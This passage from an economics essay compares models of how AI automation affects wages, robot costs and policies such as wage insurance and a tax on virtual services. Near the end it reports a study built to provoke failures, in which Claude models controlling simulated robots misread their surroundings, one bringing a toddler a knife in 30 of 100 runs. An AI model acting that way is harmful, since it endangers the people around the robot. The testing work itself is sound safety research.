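To place the present on the curve, Kording and Marinescu estimate that computers had automated about 14% of intelligence tasks by 2018. The share of cognitive jobs that were routine, such as clerical work, fell from 49% in the period 1976–1989 to about 35% in 2018. Their estimate assumes that information technology caused the whole decline of 14 percentage points, and they reason that the figure would be somewhat higher by 2025.

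They offer this estimate for the sake of argument, and it can support little more than that. The share could have fallen from 49% to 35% with the number of routine jobs unchanged, if other cognitive jobs had grown by 78%. Some routine work also moved abroad. The method counts jobs, although α_I refers to tasks, so it misses tasks that computers took over inside jobs that still exist. It also assumes there was no automation in the late 1970s, although firms had already been using computers for payroll and accounts for years.

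Marinescu says in Briefly that the current level is "closer to a potential decline in wages than no automation". That is not true of the percentage of tasks automated, since 14% is closer to zero than to 37%, but it is true of wages, because at 14% the baseline wage is within 2% of its peak. If the 14% estimate were right and AI capital stayed fixed, workers would already have had nearly all their gains from automation.

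The model offers a rough check on the 14% automation estimate, because each level of automation implies a particular physical employment share, β. If 14% of intelligence tasks were automated, β should be about 47%. The survey stand-ins for β run from 30% to about 56%. A share of 30% would mean that only 2% of intelligence tasks were automated, 44% would mean about 11%, and 56% about 25%. The 14% estimate falls within that range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any plausible estimate.

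The baseline isn't fully consistent on this point either. It sets physical capital at 4.6 units per physical worker by assuming that 30% of workers are physical, but at a share of 47%, each has only 2.9 units.

If automation went from zero to 14% between the late 1970s and 2018, β rises from 18% to 47% in the model, whereas the share of Americans in manual jobs fell over that period. This doesn't refute the mechanism, because factory automation and imports pushed the share down, but the baseline clearly leaves out forces larger than the one it describes.

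### What Kording and Marinescu would do about it

The simulations most directly support investing in physical capital, so that workers who leave intelligence jobs have more to work with. Kording and Marinescu suggest subsidies for industries such as construction and hospitality, which they think would be easier to target than a tax on AI. Doubling physical capital raises the wage at full automation from 0.70 to 0.94 and moves the wage peak to between 40% and 50% automation.

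US capital grows too slowly to raise wages much during a fast transition. At its 2024 growth rate of 2.9%, it takes about 24 years to double, and five years of such growth would raise the final wage by only 7%. A subsidy would have to speed up investment a great deal to matter in that time, and it would need funding.

This is partly why they also want to slow automation down, though they don't propose halting it. If automation did stop at 14%, with AI capital fixed, wages would be 22% higher than at full automation, but an 87% rise in output would be forgone. The stronger the saturation, the less output is lost by delaying. Automation raises wages before the peak, so slowing it too early would hold them down. A policy that slowed the growth of AI capital along with the replacement of workers would also remove what keeps wages from falling in the growing-AI runs.

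The most debatable of their ideas is a tax on virtual substitutes for in-person services. It would protect wages during the transition by keeping the two sectors complementary. In their article for Transformer, they go further and suggest that policymakers might require human labour in some parts of the economy. Keeping the sectors complementary would lower output, since at full automation an elasticity of 0.9 gives about 22% more output than the baseline's 0.6. If the tax outlasted the transition, it would also hold back long-run wage growth, which is possible only when the sectors are substitutes. The tax would immediately hurt some people, such as patients who live far from a clinic and rely on video appointments.

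Wage insurance would compensate workers displaced by automation without restricting automation itself. If they took lower-paid jobs, it would pay them part of the difference. Marinescu has pointed to the version that the United States offered to workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, which made these payments for two years and roughly paid for itself because people went back to work sooner. It reached few of the workers whom trade affected, though, so its results are weak evidence of what would happen if millions of people claimed at once.

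In the model, wage insurance would also miss many of the people whose wages fall. The reallocation effect lowers pay for everyone in physical jobs, including cooks and builders who never changed jobs and so would have nothing to claim. Helping them would take broader redistribution, funded by the owners of AI and machines. Kording and Marinescu support redistribution in principle but leave its design to others.

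## Whether robots remove the physical limit, and the contrast with Korinek and Suh

All the wage paths so far assume that machines don't replace people in physical work, so people who lose intelligence work can find physical work instead. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) make no exception for physical work. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, wages may rise forever or collapse, depending on how many hard tasks there are and how fast capital grows.

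### Automation against capital growth

Korinek and Suh break work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computation a machine would need. Teaching economics, for example, includes planning a lecture, speaking, and reading the expressions on students' faces. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. That level rises exponentially as computing improves.

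Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital, L the number of workers and A the general level of productivity. As long as labour is scarce, output is

Y = A[Φ^(1/σ)·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−Φ)^(1/σ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Kording and Marinescu use this formula for the intelligence sector, writing α_I for Φ and adding diminishing returns to scale. Korinek and Suh apply it to the whole economy. They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to 0.5, which makes all tasks complements.

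Labour is scarce when K/L is greater than Φ/(1−Φ), the same condition Kording and Marinescu use to define abundant AI. Automation can end this scarcity by leaving too few tasks that only people can do. Some workers then return to tasks that machines can also do, where a worker adds exactly as much output as one unit of capital. From then on, the wage and the return on capital both equal A. With the paper's starting values, the wage falls from about 1.40 to A = 0.5, a drop of about 64%.

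More capital postpones the collapse. At the starting stock of 4.6 units per worker, it comes when machines can do 82% of tasks, and doubling the stock raises that threshold to 90%. Households in the model choose how much to save, and automation raises the return on capital, which encourages them to save more. Wages therefore depend on how fast capital grows relative to automation.

If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, wages collapse as machines reach it, however much households save. Korinek and Suh think there may be such a limit, because the brain's computing capacity is finite. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before it is complete. In a five-year version, they collapse after about three years. Output eventually grows by 18% a year, and nearly all of it goes to the owners of capital.

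If task complexity has no limit, the outcome depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages grow twice as fast as the share of human-only tasks shrinks, as long as that share shrinks by no more than 9% a year. If it shrinks by 1% a year, wages grow by 2% a year in the long run, similar to wage growth in rich countries over the past century. Between 9% and 18%, faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18% wages collapse.

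Another of Korinek and Suh's simulations comes closest to the situation Kording and Marinescu describe. In it, AI rapidly automates a large group of tasks, such as cognitive jobs, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has built up to make labour scarce again. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline run with AI capital fixed, wages fall by only about a fifth from their peak.

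### Where the displaced workers go

| | Kording and Marinescu | Korinek and Suh |
|---|---|---|
| What machines can take over | Intelligence tasks | All tasks |
| Elasticities of substitution | 0.6 between sectors, 0.6 between machines and workers in physical production, 2.2 between intelligence tasks | 0.5 between all tasks |
| Capital | AI capital and physical capital, which are not interchangeable | One kind, usable in any automated task |
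| Saving | Not modelled | Chosen by households |
| Returns to scale | Slightly diminishing in the intelligence sector | Constant |
| Wage at full automation | What a physical worker adds to output | What a unit of capital earns |

The last row largely follows from the first. At full automation in Kording and Marinescu's baseline, with AI capital at 9, a physical worker earns 0.70 and a unit of AI capital earns about 0.25. Workers stay in physical jobs because anyone who went back to intelligence work would compete with AI and earn only what it earns. Korinek and Suh's workers have no such protected sector, so their pay falls to what machines earn once machines can do everything.

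Kording and Marinescu's separate elasticities suit their question better than Korinek and Suh's single elasticity, which can't make intelligence tasks easy to swap for one another while keeping intelligence and physical work hard to swap. But Kording and Marinescu leave out saving, which is a significant omission. When displaced workers crowd into physical jobs, the machines there become more valuable, and investors would presumably build more of them. Kording and Marinescu mention this but don't model it. Korinek and Suh prove that in their model, saving keeps wages at least as high as they would be with fixed capital. If something similar holds in the two-sector model, the late fall in wages in the fixed-capital run is probably too steep.

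Kording and Marinescu set physical capital at 4.6 units per physical worker because Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units per worker. The figure is less empirical than it looks, because Korinek and Suh chose it to make labour's share of income 66% in an economy with no separate physical sector.

A physical bottleneck has opposite effects on workers in the two models. Korinek and Suh try adding an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. The shortage holds back capital growth, and wages eventually fall to the return on capital even if the supply of hard tasks is unlimited. In their illustration, the fixed input earns 10% of output and wages peak after about ten years. In Kording and Marinescu's model, the bottleneck is physical production, which needs workers, so they benefit when cheap intelligence makes physical output more valuable. If the bottleneck were copper or land instead,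 its owners would get the gains.

### Could AI remove its own bottleneck?

The economist Andrey Fradkin, who took part in the 2026 conversation with Marinescu and Benzell, found it strange to imagine unlimited intelligence alongside a fixed physical sector. He suggested that enough intelligence would make robots work, including robots that could learn and copy themselves. He was presenting the technologists' case. *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes that case in more detail. It argues that an AI able to do essentially all remote work could probably operate robots too, that the robots' moving parts would not be too hard to build, and that automated physical labour would then set off rapid physical growth.

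Kording and Marinescu's definition of the intelligence sector strengthens this objection. The sector covers whatever people can do virtually, which includes steering a robot arm from another city. An AI that did all virtual work could steer any robot that a remote operator can. People would keep only the physical jobs for which suitable robots don't exist or cost too much.

Korinek and Suh also treat much of the difficulty of physical work as a shortage of computation. They cite Moravec's paradox, Hans Moravec's observation that some things people find effortless, such as seeing, are very demanding for machines. Walking over uneven ground feels easy because a large part of the brain is devoted to such skills. If computation is the main obstacle, physical tasks are further up the same ranking of complexity, and machines will reach them as computing improves. Korinek and Suh expect advances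 in robotics to affect non-routine manual jobs much as AI affects cognitive ones.

The kind of machines AI helps to build matters a great deal for wages. In Kording and Marinescu's equations, ten times as much physical capital roughly doubles the wage at full automation, from 0.70 to 1.37. If physical capital and AI capital both grew without limit, output would approach a ceiling about five times as high as the old one. Nearly all of that output would go to workers, because they would be the only scarce input left.

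That favorable result depends on the assumption that machines and physical workers are complements. That assumption is reasonable for an oven, which is of little use without a cook, but not for a robot that does the cook's whole job. Such robots could remove the limit on output while holding a cook's pay down to the cost of the robot.

AI could also raise productivity throughout the economy by speeding up research. Korinek and Suh include this effect in an extension of their model. It raises A, so wages can grow even after they have collapsed to the return on capital. Kording and Marinescu leave technical change in physical production for future research. In their model, extra intelligence makes physical output more valuable but doesn't make it easier to produce, an assumption the technologists dispute.

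### The reply from robot prices

Kording and Marinescu's main reply is that robots are getting cheaper much more slowly than AI. They report that the average price of an industrial robot, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. That is a fall of roughly 5% a year, compared with 75% a year for a price that halves every six months. They add that the decline in robot prices is slowing, as it usually does for physical goods. But their source dates from 2021, so the last few years of the decline were a forecast.

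In the conversation with Fradkin, Marinescu added that engineers have been improving industrial machinery for a long time, and that robots still have to be made from materials and maintained. Most industrial robots are also built for one use, which makes them cheap and effective, while a language model can do many kinds of work. She was fairly confident that replacing people with robots in most jobs would not be cost-effective in the short to medium run, but less sure about the long run.

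This is a good reply to the claim that robots will soon be everywhere, but it doesn't settle what happens in the long run. Past prices come from a period when people designed and programmed robots, and when robots weren't intelligent enough to be versatile, and the objection is that AI will change both.

### Relabelling the physical sector

If robots do learn to replace people at scale, Kording and Marinescu suggest that their model could keep the same equations with its sectors redefined. The physical sector could become the "human domain", meaning all tasks where replacing people is unprofitable or regulation prevents it, and the intelligence sector could become the "machine domain". Fradkin granted that something like this could hold even with capable robots, for example if people still wanted human teachers.

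The relabelling preserves the algebra, since the formula for output doesn't refer to bodies or buildings. Output still has a ceiling if the human domain complements the machine domain and doesn't grow. But the relabelling loses the original version's testable prediction that cooking, building, nursing and classroom teaching will outlast work done at a computer, because the human domain is now defined as whatever work survives.

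Many of the model's numbers would also no longer apply. The estimate that 30% of workers are physical comes from a survey question about using feet or legs, which is little help in estimating who would work in a human domain of teachers and judges. The argument for fast growth would also weaken. AI capital can double every six months because it consists of computing power and software, but the growth of a machine domain full of robots would depend partly on how fast factories could build them.

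A more serious difficulty is that the boundary would keep moving as robots improved. The human domain would shrink and its weight in output, τ, would fall, but the model treats τ as a constant. The wage at full automation falls with τ and approaches zero as τ does. What happens to workers then depends on how fast the boundary moves compared with how fast capital grows. Korinek and Suh analyze this race, but Kording and Marinescu's model can't be used to determine its outcome because it doesn't include saving.

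Kording and Marinescu concede that wages would fall to zero if capital could replace all labour, though they consider this unlikely because complex robots are expensive and regulation could make them more so. This concession is close to Korinek and Suh's case of limited complexity, but it slightly overstates the fall in wages because Kording and Marinescu's formula assumes people can do nothing useful in a fully automated sector. Korinek and Suh let people work alongside the machines for the same return, so wages stop falling at that return, though it could still be far too little to live on.

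If regulation is what protects the human domain, its survival is a political choice that reduces output. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which society might reserve for people even when machines could do them. Enough such jobs can keep wages growing. But when they simulate a government that holds back automation to maximise wage growth, the economy eventually loses almost all of the output it could have had.

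### What robots can do and what they cost

The best evidence on robot costs is Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (September 2026). It found that robots can perform about three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States but are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. Marinescu sits on Anthropic's economic advisory board, so this support is not wholly independent.

*로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report, describes an analysis by Anthropic's researchers of about 19,000 tasks in roughly 900 occupations, weighted by working time and employment. Physical tasks took up 46% of working hours, and robots could do 74% of these, or 34% of all hours. The researchers distinguished between tasks that robots can do only in places designed for them, such as assembly lines, those they can do in fairly orderly places, such as warehouses, and those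 they can do in unpredictable places, such as roads. Anthropic notes that robots can do most of these tasks only in limited settings.

The study's welding example helps explain the gap between 74% and 0.3%. A robot with a camera and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the quality of the work. 최 reports that automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Packing is one of the few jobs where robots can compete on cost, partly because they can do 97% of the work.

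If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, Anthropic expects the cost-competitive share to reach 10% in 40 years. 최 gives that rate as about 3% a year, which adds up to a 70% fall over 40 years. The forecast is very sensitive to the rate. If prices fell by 10% a year, the share would reach 10% in about 12 years, and if they fell by 20% a year, in under six. A single further price cut of 20% would raise the share only to 0.8%.

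Higher wages would also make robots more competitive. If nothing else changed, wages at 3.4 times today's level would have the same effect as a 70% cut in robot prices. In Kording and Marinescu's run with AI capital doubling every six months, wages rise sevenfold in five years, which by itself would seem to make robots competitive long before Anthropic's 40 years are up. But the price of physical output, measured like wages in units of the final good, rises about thirtyfold in the same run. Robots are physical products, so they would stay too expensive if they came from the same overstretched physical sector. The model's protection for workers therefore depends on AI not making robots much easier to build.

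AI has already made one part of robotics much faster. In August 2025, Anthropic asked teams of employees with no robotics expertise to do a series of tasks with an off-the-shelf robot dog. Its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, could not do the tasks alone and got stuck on connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that by June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at everything the teams had completed. They stress that language models are still far from solving robotics. The result fits both sides of the argument. Getting a robot running takes a lot of intelligence work, which AI can make much cheaper, but the price of the robot dog itself stays the same.

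General-purpose models have also become better at controlling robots directly. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Argon taught a humanoid robot to play cornhole, a beanbag-throwing game, and how Astra, another general-purpose model, beat the best robot-specific models at handling objects. Because neither model was designed for robotics, these results support the view that weak intelligence was part of what limited robots.

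In their own experiments, Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first described in text and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so the rates don't carry over to real homes. Still, an employer who has to pay someone to watch a robot saves much less by buying one.

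They also collected decades of predictions about household robots, most of them too optimistic. In 2005, a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020. This record is a reason to doubt confident dates, though those forecasters did not have general-purpose AI that could control a robot.

Anthropic's historical data allow a rough comparison with Korinek and Suh's thresholds. Over the past 50 years, robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do before. If human-only tasks across the whole economy disappeared at that pace, wages would grow about 4% a year under Korinek and Suh's parameter values, and would collapse only if automation went nine times as fast. This comparison is somewhat too favorable to workers, since AI is taking over intelligence tasks much faster than 2% a year. Average wages can also hide losses for the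 people directly affected. Anthropic found that over the same 50 years, pay and employment fell further in the jobs most exposed to robots than in others.
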